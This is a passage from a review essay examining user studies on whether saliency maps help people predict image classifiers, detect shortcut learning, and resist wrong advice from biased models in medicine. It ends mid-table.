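The earlier experiment in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) is the closest match to this design outside the husky and leaf tasks. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect the cat or the horse in 14 photographs from PASCAL VOC. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples in which the network had detected the animal, missed it, or detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for the examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

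People with maps predicted the network's behavior correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without maps. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and equals less than one photograph out of 14. All groups overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. They also predicted its mistakes less often than random guessing would have.

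The participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were parts of the animal or objects close to it, such as legs, ears or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. For horses, people with maps mentioned the background and color less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties that maps can't highlight, such as contrast or lighting. If a network relies on one of these, a map could make people less likely to suspect the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because nobody had established which features this network used.

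Shen and Huang (2020) found that saliency maps made people worse at guessing how a network had misclassified a photograph. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, they showed online workers a misclassified photograph, told them the correct label, and asked them to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, made with three methods. In the first experiment, workers with maps were right 73% of the time and workers without maps 81%. A stricter second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both groups and put no worker in both. Workers with maps were right 63% of the time and workers without maps 73%.

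This is an unusual test of predicting a model, because the workers saw no examples from which to learn its behavior and the maps stayed in view. They could do well by common sense, because the researchers drew the four other options at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If a network mislabels a picture of a bathroom and one of the options is "shower curtain", people can guess that answer without a map. Seeing five maps at once may have distracted them from the obvious answer.

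Shen and Huang also sorted the network's mistakes by probable cause. One category, which is relevant to shortcuts, covered mistakes that came from the background or scene, such as labeling a bathroom "shower curtain" when it didn't have one. On these mistakes, workers with maps were right 54% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 75% for workers without maps. In the second experiment, the figures were 41% and 59%. The category had at most 18 photographs per group, and the researchers judged the causes by eye. Still, because maps highlight where the network's evidence lies, they might have been expected to help most on these photographs.

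Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) also left the maps in view. They tested their framework, *HIVE*, with 950 online workers, who saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes, and chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The classes were unnamed, so prior knowledge was of little use, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, workers identified the model's prediction 69.2% of the time when the prediction was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. With photographs from ImageNet, the figures were 48.0% and 35.6%.

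These workers did better than chance, but they may have learned only which of four maps looks most convincing. The same study tested BagNet, a network that builds a heatmap of evidence for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. A worker who could add up the colors in each map would therefore always identify the predicted class, without knowing what the network uses to recognize a bird. In practice, workers identified it 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, so they often failed to find the answer even though the maps contained it.

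The main tasks in HIVE test whether people can identify correct answers, not whether they can predict the model's behavior. In one, workers chose which of the four classes was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but 26.4% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. In another, they saw one answer with its map and judged whether the answer was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, no group judged the answers without maps, so the maps may not be the reason workers were so willing to believe them.

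In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network's answers about photographs were correct. Participants saw each photograph with the network's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a saliency map. A third of the photographs contained small changes designed to fool the network. On ImageNet photographs, people who saw a Grad-CAM map were right 72.58% of the time, compared with 72.44% for people who saw only the answer and its confidence. On photographs of dog breeds, the figures were 60.56% and 61.71%.

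Another group saw maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the network. They scored 72.06% and 61.67%, so a map of the network's evidence helped people no more than a map of the main object. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in ImageNet, groups with heatmaps did up to four points better than the group with confidence alone. But these heatmaps included those from the program that ignored the network, and the result did not hold for dogs.

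The participants already had the network's answer, so this experiment says little about whether they could have predicted it. The table compares the tasks.

| Study | Participants' task | Map of the tested image in view | Comparison | Main result with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | Predict the model's answer | No | 62.9% without maps | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) |
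| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict whether the model detects the animal | No | 55.1% without maps | 60.7% |
| Shen and Huang, second experiment | Pick the model's wrong label | Yes | 73% without maps | 63% |
| Kim and colleagues, birds | Pick the model's answer from four maps | Yes | 25% by guessing | 69.2% if the model was right, 53.6% if wrong |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Judge whether the model's answer is correct | Yes | 72.44% with confidence only | 72.58% (Grad-CAM) |

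Only the first two rows measure whether people learned something about a model that they could apply to a new image. Both results are positive, but they differ greatly in size. Müller notes that even the three tasks of Colin and colleagues demand different things of people, although people are always told to predict the model.

### Predicting a model and detecting its shortcut

Fel (2024), one of the two lead researchers in the husky experiment, concludes in his thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that saliency maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. The husky task was simple in several ways, including that the cue, snow, covered an area large enough for a coarse map to show. Grad-CAM and occlusion, which highlight broad areas, did best on the snow, while the plain gradient did poorly. The gradient was among the best methods on leaves, where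 the evidence was fine detail. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient maps break up a large area such as snow into many specks, which a viewer may mistake for separate small features.

The background also appeared in every picture, so participants could observe the rule in all fifteen examples and apply it to every test picture. A cue as rare as the copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horses would appear in only about three of the fifteen examples.

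Even someone who discovered a rare cue would gain little in a prediction test. Suppose a person predicts 60% of a classifier's answers, then notices the tag and predicts every tagged picture correctly. If 20% of the pictures have the tag, their accuracy rises to

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 68\%$$

That is about half a picture more in a test with seven pictures. A forward prediction test could therefore fail to identify a person who had found a serious shortcut.

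A high score can overstate how well people understand a model, because they can predict its decisions without being able to say what it uses. Some participants in the line graph experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. In the husky task, a person might predict the classifier well with the rule "bright at the bottom means wolf" and never think of snow, but an engineer fixing the training data would need to know that the brightness was snow.

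The score also doesn't measure whether people considered the rule a defect. The leaf task used the same measure, and participants who did well on it had learned a sensible way to tell two plant families apart. The test didn't require them to distinguish a botanical feature from an accident of the dataset. In the husky task, people could hardly miss that something was wrong, because the classifier misclassified half of the pictures. Someone who checks a classifier before deployment usually sees far fewer mistakes.

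The husky result is still good evidence that maps can help people find and use a rule nobody has told them about, since participants without maps saw the same mistakes and did much worse. But the husky participants knew that the AI made mistakes, and their whole task was to work out how it decides. The practitioners who examined the bird classifier in Balayn and colleagues' study seldom looked for a rule behind correct answers.

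## Do saliency maps protect clinicians from a biased model?

Most participants in the experiments so far had to judge a model, whereas a doctor who uses one has to judge a patient. Young and colleagues suggested that maps could help the doctor by showing when a prediction rests on something irrelevant. A trial with 457 clinicians tested a similar idea with planted shortcuts. Clinicians who saw such maps still made more mistakes than they had without any AI.

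### Clinicians and auditors

Auditors check a model, usually before anyone uses it on patients. They can compute maps for thousands of images, sort them into groups, pick out every X-ray with a hospital token, or erase the token and run the model again. A clinician sees one patient at a time, often with a single map and only a few minutes. But the clinician also has the patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results, and can use them to reject a wrong prediction without knowing what caused it.

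An auditor and a clinician can also learn different things from the same map. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) reports that a model for acute respiratory failure focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure, and warns that the model might do poorly on patients without one. This is useful to an auditor, who cares about groups of patients. But when a clinician's patient has a pacemaker, the map doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because pacemakers are associated with heart failure. At most, it shows that the prediction is based on something the clinician already knew.

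Noticing a shortcut can make a clinician's diagnoses worse. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital token and correctly diagnoses 85 of 100 patients at the hospital that supplied its training images. A clinician would correctly diagnose 75 of them unaided. If she sees the token highlighted on every map and therefore ignores the model, she misdiagnoses ten more patients than if she had followed it. An auditor should still reject the model, because it would probably fail at another hospital.

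### A trial with planted shortcuts

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) published the trial in the medical journal JAMA as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In an online survey, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

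The first two vignettes came without AI and measured baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague, as The Hospitalist reports. A standard model supplied the predictions for three of the six AI vignettes and a biased model supplied the other three. Participants did not know which kind they were seeing. The trial's registry record, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three biases, of which each participant encountered one:

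- The model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia.
- It gave every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more a high score for heart failure.
- It gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The other two diagnoses kept their standard scores. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores, which ran from 0 to 100. The other 226 also saw a Grad-CAM map for every score above 50.

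According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model that the researchers presented as a pneumonia detector was trained to predict age. Its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A researcher on the team explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the maps for the biased heart failure model highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such maps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

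Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model harmed diagnosis mainly by lowering specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This is expected from models that err by giving scores that are too high. Saliency maps did little to prevent this drop.

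### What the confidence interval leaves open

With the biased model, clinicians who had maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who had only scores. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so maps could do slight harm, have no effect, or undo as much as 64% of the 11.3-point loss. The trial didn't find a benefit, but it can't rule out a useful one, so the abstract's conclusion that maps did not mitigate the harm is stronger than the data support.

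The result is strong evidence that maps don't fully protect clinicians from a biased model. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points below their baseline, and in the direct comparison with the baseline, the estimated loss with maps is at least 4.9 points. A hospital that hopes maps will make a biased model safe should give more weight to this remaining loss than to the uncertain 2.3-point gain.

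The small gain might not come from noticing the bias. Maps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain for the standard model, which had no planted bias. If the maps had exposed the bias to many clinicians, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model than with the standard one.

Jabbour's explanation, in the University of Michigan article, is that a clinician has to understand what the map means. With the age model, a clinician who sees color on the bones has to connect bones with age and then realize that the model treats old age as pneumonia. Even then she might not object, because pneumonia is more common in old people. The filter on the COPD X-rays would have been even harder to recognize, because it had no particular location.

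Each participant also saw only three predictions from the biased model. An auditor with the full dataset could compare scores for patients aged 79 and 81 and find the jump in scores without a saliency map. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should look for biased behavior before a model is deployed.

Another gap is that, under the trial's rule, low scores come without a map, so a clinician has nothing to inspect when a biased model scores a patient too low. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to give women low scores. Such wrong reassurance can be very harmful. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found)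 fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at those images less closely.

The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' trial were younger than the average clinician, with a median age of 34, and they completed a web survey instead of treating patients. They were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers note that other clinicians might understand the maps better. Radiologists would be the obvious group to test.

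### Wrong advice without a shortcut

Three newer studies tested whether maps help people resist wrong advice, but none of them planted a shortcut. In two, the wrong advice came from a model's ordinary mistakes. In the third, the researchers altered the advice by hand.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and doctors on photographs of skin. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice and also judged every photograph without it. The table gives the change in accuracy with the advice, in percentage points.

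| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Grad-CAM had the smallest effect, with results almost the same as for advice without an explanation.

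In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, with or without maps, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. The design provides only weak support for that conclusion. The physicians' unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. A physician who switches from one wrong disease to the AI's wrong disease also counts as wrong both times, so a change in accuracy can't reveal that the advice influenced her. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

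Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their average scores were highest in that condition, but even the largest gap, 8.1 points between the prediction alone and the language model's explanation, was not statistically significant. Saliency maps raised the physicians' confidence by about three points, while the prediction alone did not raise it significantly.

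*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency maps with written explanations for chest X-rays. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors with training in chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 cases: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions, 70% of which were right.

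Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, people with maps were 6.2 points more accurate than people with text alone, but this doesn't show that maps protect people better than no explanation would. Participants also liked the maps least and thought that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. This general distrust may be part of why maps were safer than text.

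Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Compared with no explanation, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match the advice, meaning that a good map came with a wrong suggestion or a poor map came with a right one. The second case resembles the earlier token example, in which the map looks wrong but the answer is right. Radiologists would give a faithful map of a shortcut a low rating, because they rate its medical content and not whether it reflects the model. These results suggest that such a map would help a clinician when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer and mislead her when it leads to a right one.

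The most favorable result for maps comes from breast radiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues published in European Radiology in 2026. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM maps. The AI recommended a category on a scale similar to BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of these recommendations by one category.

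Half of the altered recommendations appeared before the radiologist had decided. The radiologists followed 65 of these 180 recommendations (36.1%) without maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The other half appeared after a first reading, and the radiologists then changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) without maps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them. The least experienced pair benefited most. When the advice came first, they followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations without maps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with maps.

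The effect of the maps is probably smaller than these counts suggest. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following an altered recommendation that came first were 0.56 times as high with maps. Applying that ratio to the starting rate of 36.1% gives about 24%, not 17.8%. More importantly, the readings with maps came last. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had worked with an AI that was often wrong. Either experience could have made them more skeptical. A group that read twice with AI and no maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

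The errors may also have been easier to catch because the researchers created them by changing the recommended category after the model had produced it. If the maps still came from the unaltered model, a radiologist could see a bright patch over a suspicious lump next to a recommendation that was too mild, and notice the conflict. A shortcut produces no such conflict, because the map and the wrong answer come from the same calculation.

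### What wrong advice reveals about shortcuts

These studies are relevant to shortcut learning because a mistake caused by a shortcut reaches the clinician as wrong advice. People followed a substantial share of wrong recommendations even when they were shown a saliency map, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when the mistake comes from a hospital token.

Clinicians could well do worse, because a model that relies on a shortcut is usually right, which gives them time to come to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

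The benefits in the newer studies are harder to apply to detecting shortcuts. Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists could reject an altered recommendation by judging that mammogram correctly, without discovering why the AI was wrong, and the study did not measure whether they could do so. The same is true of the people who resisted wrong advice about skin images or chest X-rays. Only the trial by Jabbour and colleagues used maps of an actual shortcut. Its accuracy measure was based on diagnoses, so a clinician could have recognized the bias and still been wrong about the patient.

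Xu and colleagues' figures for lay people do allow a rough estimate of when following such advice stops paying. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If the effects of right and wrong advice stay the same, the average change in accuracy for people with Grad-CAM maps is

$$9.5p - 15.3(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 62%. Without an explanation, the threshold is 63%, so the maps hardly change it. A model with a shortcut can be far above the threshold on average but far below it for patients on whom the shortcut fails. For example, the pneumonia model in the JAMA trial was wrong about every patient over 80 who did not have pneumonia. An auditor can find such a group by breaking down the model's accuracy by age, but a clinician at the bedside has only one patient from the group to go by.

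## Why do researchers read the user studies differently?

In a 2024 review of 68 user studies, Müller called saliency maps a "valuable tool" for detecting a model's biases, citing two studies by Adebayo and colleagues as part of the evidence. But Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the first, a 2020 test with defective dog classifiers, that people fail to identify defective models with saliency maps. From the larger 2022 study, which included a warned group, they concluded that the maps were ineffective for people who didn't know about the cue. The researchers disagree mainly about what an explanation has to achieve to count as useful, although the review also contains some errors that make the evidence look stronger than it is.

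### What the review's percentages count

Müller included studies that measured what people could do with the maps, such as predicting a model's answer, and left out those that only asked whether people liked or trusted the explanations. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no explanation. Among these, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a cost and 70.2% a null result, meaning no detectable difference. That is 26, 14 and 33 studies, or 73 in total instead of 47, because a study counts once in every category for which it has at least one result. At least

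$$26 + 33 - 47 = 12$$

studies must therefore have reported both a benefit and a null result.

Müller's table can list a study as both a benefit and a null result if the study tests several kinds of map, task or measure. In the husky and wolf task of Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 62.9% to 84.1%. The table lists this task both ways, presumably because some of the other methods did not help significantly. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, LRP maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, and the table lists only a benefit. A reader who relied on these categories would think the much larger effect was the more doubtful one.

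For the same reason, subtracting the percentage of studies that found harms from the percentage that found benefits does not give a net success rate. Müller warns against overinterpreting these percentages, since they show that an outcome occurred in a study but not how strong or consistent it was. The studies also differ in quality. Müller did not exclude any for weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

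Müller instead groups the studies by what the task demands. Maps seldom helped people classify pictures, and they did not help them understand why a model confuses two similar classes. They helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases. Müller reasons that maps show the location of a model's evidence, so they help when that location alone is enough to identify the problem.

### The evidence on bias detection

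Müller cites eight publications for these benefits, but most of them can't show how much the maps contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues questioned the same students before and after they saw explanations. Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group, and Sun and colleagues interviewed practitioners about what they thought of the maps. All participants in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues saw maps. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* compared participants' answers with random guessing. According to Müller, they did better than chance with Grad-CAM but not with Integrated Gradients, and the maps helped less with recognizing that a model did not rely on a cue.

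That leaves three publications that compared showing people saliency maps with showing them no explanation: the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the experiments by Colin and colleagues, and a 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues that used the same kinds of task. The result for huskies and wolves is strong, but three publications, two of them with similar designs, are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

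The caption study by Kim and colleagues is not among the eight studies listed as evidence. It tested bias detection directly, and people did hardly better than guessing. Müller discusses this result as a risk of using saliency maps. The benefits would have looked less consistent if the list had included it.

### Checking the review against the two dog studies

Müller writes that people who saw maps in the two studies were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one. In the 2022 study, people who saw SmoothGrad maps were less likely to recommend the biased model, whether or not they had been warned. But only the warned participants were more likely to recommend the normal model when they saw maps, giving it a 4 with maps and a 3 without. Unwarned participants gave it a 4 either way.

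The 2020 study can't support either part, because it had no group without maps. The paper calls the normal model its "control condition", which may be why Müller's table lists the study as if it had a no-explanation baseline. Removing the study would lower the overall share of studies with a benefit only from 55.3% to 54.3%, but it would make more difference to the short list of studies on bias detection.

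Müller's review also appears to cite the wrong paper for a comparison of different defects. Müller credits Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper with showing that maps led to more realistic ratings of models with shortcuts, but not of models with wrong training labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds. That paper tested only normal and shortcut models. The comparison comes from their 2020 paper, and it is less favorable to maps than Müller suggests. With gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels, but 2, 2 and 3 for the shortcut model. People were therefore better at rejecting the model with wrong labels, which gave visibly wrong answers.

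### A lower rating or an outright rejection

Even with these errors corrected, the 2022 ratings can support either verdict. Müller counts a rating below the control group's as a benefit, while Adebayo and colleagues require participants to "conclusively reject" the shortcut model. The table shows how the median ratings from both studies measure up to three possible standards.

| Study and map | Lower than the same model without maps? | Lower than the normal model with maps? | Below the neutral rating of 3? |
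|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, SmoothGrad, not warned | Yes (3 against 4) | Yes (3 against 4) | No |
| 2022, SmoothGrad, warned | Yes (3 against 4) | Yes (3 against 4) | No |
| 2020, gradient | Not tested | Yes (2 against 4) | Yes |
| 2020, SmoothGrad | Not tested | Yes (2 against 4) | Yes |
| 2020, Integrated Gradients | Not tested | No (3 against 3) | No |

The first standard measures whether maps change people's judgment of a defective model. An explanation that made people suspicious of every model would also meet it, so studies also need the comparison with a normal model. The last standard measures whether people's judgment would be enough to stop the model. Adebayo and colleagues are even stricter. They did not consider a median rating of 2 a convincing rejection when some participants still recommended the model. They never say how low the ratings would have to be, so their standard is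 hard to apply to other studies.

Which standard is appropriate depends on how a company uses the ratings. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each reviewer approves a shortcut model 80% of the time without maps and 50% of the time with them. If one reviewer decides, the company still releases half of its shortcut models. If any of three reviewers can veto a release and they judge independently, the share falls to

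$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

compared with 0.8³, or about 51%, without maps. The same effect is inadequate for the first company and quite useful for the second. But vetoes have a price. If each reviewer approves a normal model 80% of the time, the second company also blocks about half of its normal models. Reviewers who look at the same maps are also likely to miss the same cues, so the real benefit of adding reviewers would be smaller.

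### What the participants have to do

A study can measure whether people trust a model, recommend it, name its shortcut or predict its answers, and these measures can give different results. Trust is a poor measure of detection because many other things influence it. Müller excludes trust ratings for a similar reason but includes the recommendations from the dog studies, which are also opinions on a five-point scale.

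Whether someone recommends a model depends on both what they noticed and what they consider acceptable. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The paper gives no numbers, so it's unclear how common this was. But it weakens the case for using outright rejection to measure detection, since some of the people who gave the shortcut model a 3 or a 4 may have found the cue and not minded it. This could also help explain why the warning in the 2022 study made so little difference to people with maps.

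Recommendations can also reflect things other than the map, such as the predicted breeds in the 2020 study. There, only 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps said they rated the normal model as they did because the map highlighted what they expected.

Asking people to name the cue avoids both problems, but the question can reveal the cue. Sixt and colleagues asked people whether each of five listed attributes, such as color, was relevant to the model. This measures what people believe about the model more directly than a recommendation does, but it can't show whether they would have thought of color themselves. An open question can, but researchers then have to decide which answers count as correct.

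Researchers also disagree because some cite results about maps and others cite results about people. The 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues contains both. In one experiment, a network told dogs from birds by the background, and a program compared the network's maps with a reference map. The reference map covered only the background, weighted by the importance each method gave to the same background without an animal. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 attribution methods. With an unweighted reference map, no method scored above 0.70, but they took both results as evidence that maps can diagnose this kind of shortcut. Their study with people then found that participants did not convincingly reject a model with a similar defect. Sixt and colleagues fairly cite the paper as evidence both that explanations may help find biases and that people often rely on predictions instead of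 explanations.

### What the maps have to beat

The same rating could count as a success, a tie or a failure, depending on the baseline. In the 2022 study, warned participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3. That is better than the 4 from people who saw only predictions, equal to the 3 from people who saw influential training images, and worse than the 2 from people who saw concept scores.

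Chance is the easiest baseline to beat, because people can beat it by learning from anything they see, including the model's predictions. Müller found that in every study that compared people's performance with guessing, people who saw maps did not beat chance in at least one condition. Comparing them with a group that sees the same pictures and predictions without maps is a better test, because it shows what the maps add.

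Saliency maps usually do worst when researchers compare them with other explanations. In 25 of the 68 studies, researchers compared ordinary saliency maps with extended maps or other explanations, and the ordinary maps did worse in 76% of those 25. Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so the figure probably exaggerates how inferior the maps are. The maps may still help people, since a map can be worse than another explanation but better than none.

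### Does a more accurate explanation help people more?

Some disappointing results could be due to inaccurate maps rather than people's difficulty in using them. These causes are hard to separate in real networks because nobody knows exactly what a correct map would show. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 experiment by simulating both the data and the AI.

Each line graph was a random zigzag of 200 points. The researchers added either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random position, and the simulated AI classified the graph by which one they had added. Other peaks and valleys in the zigzag looked similar, so people needed the highlighting to know which one determined the class. The highlighting remained visible during the test, but it showed only the position, so it could not reveal the answer. To make an explanation less accurate, the researchers shifted the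 highlighted stretch sideways without changing its general appearance.

The 200 participants practiced on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterward, the participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
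|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate explanations helped overall. People predicted somewhat better with perfect explanations than with those at 85% overlap, but slightly more people named the right pattern at 85%. Neither difference is large enough to show which explanation was better.

The results also show why a tally of null results can mislead. Neither the drop from 100% to 85% overlap nor the drop from 70% to 55% significantly reduced accuracy, so a tally would count both as null results. But only the second is good evidence that the difference is small. For the first, accuracy was 6.6 points lower (95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher), so the loss could be substantial or zero. For the second, it was 1.9 points lower (95% confidence interval from 7.0 points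 lower to 3.2 points higher). That interval rules out a loss of ten points, or two more wrong answers out of 20, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest loss that would matter.

Even with perfect explanations (100% overlap), only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the rest stayed near chance, so the average of 69.0% describes few of them well. Of those 23, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none, though some of these 11 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words.

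People's own impressions were an even less reliable guide. With perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. The share was still 40% with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap, although people's predictions in both cases were hardly better than guesses. A study that measured only how well people thought they understood the AI would have missed most of this failure.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped, or whether poor highlighting was worse than none. The simulated AI also always followed the intended rule instead of a shortcut, so a correct explanation never highlighted anything suspicious. When a model does use a shortcut, a map can accurately show flawed reasoning. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the explanation and the soundness of the model's reasoning separately, to test whether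 people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation shows it accurately.

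## Do other tools help people find shortcuts better?

A saliency map is worth computing only if it shows people more than they could learn from the pictures and the model's answers alone. Sixt and colleagues used pictures sorted by the model's score as a baseline for two more elaborate kinds of explanation. Their study shows how much people can find without an explanation, but it didn't test saliency maps, so we can't tell from it whether the sorted pictures would beat a map.

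### Pictures sorted by the model's score

The baseline is a grid of 50 pictures in five columns. The outer columns hold pictures that the model assigns to one class or the other with high confidence, and the middle column holds those it classifies with low confidence. Sorting can make a shortcut stand out. Suppose that 10 of 50 horse pictures have a copyright tag, and that the tag raises the score more than anything else. All ten then land in the column with the highest scores, which would contain about two if the pictures were arranged at random. The grid can't prove that the model relies on the tag, because the tagged pictures may have something else in common.

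The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that they would know the right answers. Each animal consists of eight blocks, and the two differ in whether one pair of legs sits further in or further out along the spine. When the legs were in between these positions, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, so a network could use color to classify them more accurately. Stretchies with clear leg positions also tended to have rounder blocks. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

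The researchers then ran an intervention test to measure which features the trained network used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for color, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. The last two figures are close, but background changes moved the score up or down at random, while shape changes moved it in a more consistent direction. The researchers therefore counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant, a subtle distinction to expect a lay person to make.

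One rival to the grid was a set of counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers $z$ and computes the score as $w \cdot z + b$. It is invertible, meaning that any such list can be turned back into a picture. Replacing $z$ with

$$z + \alpha w$$

raises the score by $\alpha \, w \cdot w$, and the picture made from the new list shows what that rise looks like. Participants saw rows of animals that gradually changed from one kind into the other.

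The other tool showed a set of concepts, which were recurring patterns a program found in the network's activations. Each concept appeared as a row of example pictures with the matching region highlighted.

The 240 participants were lay people with academic degrees, and they first watched three tutorial videos. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings or copying, which left 192. Each saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

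| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
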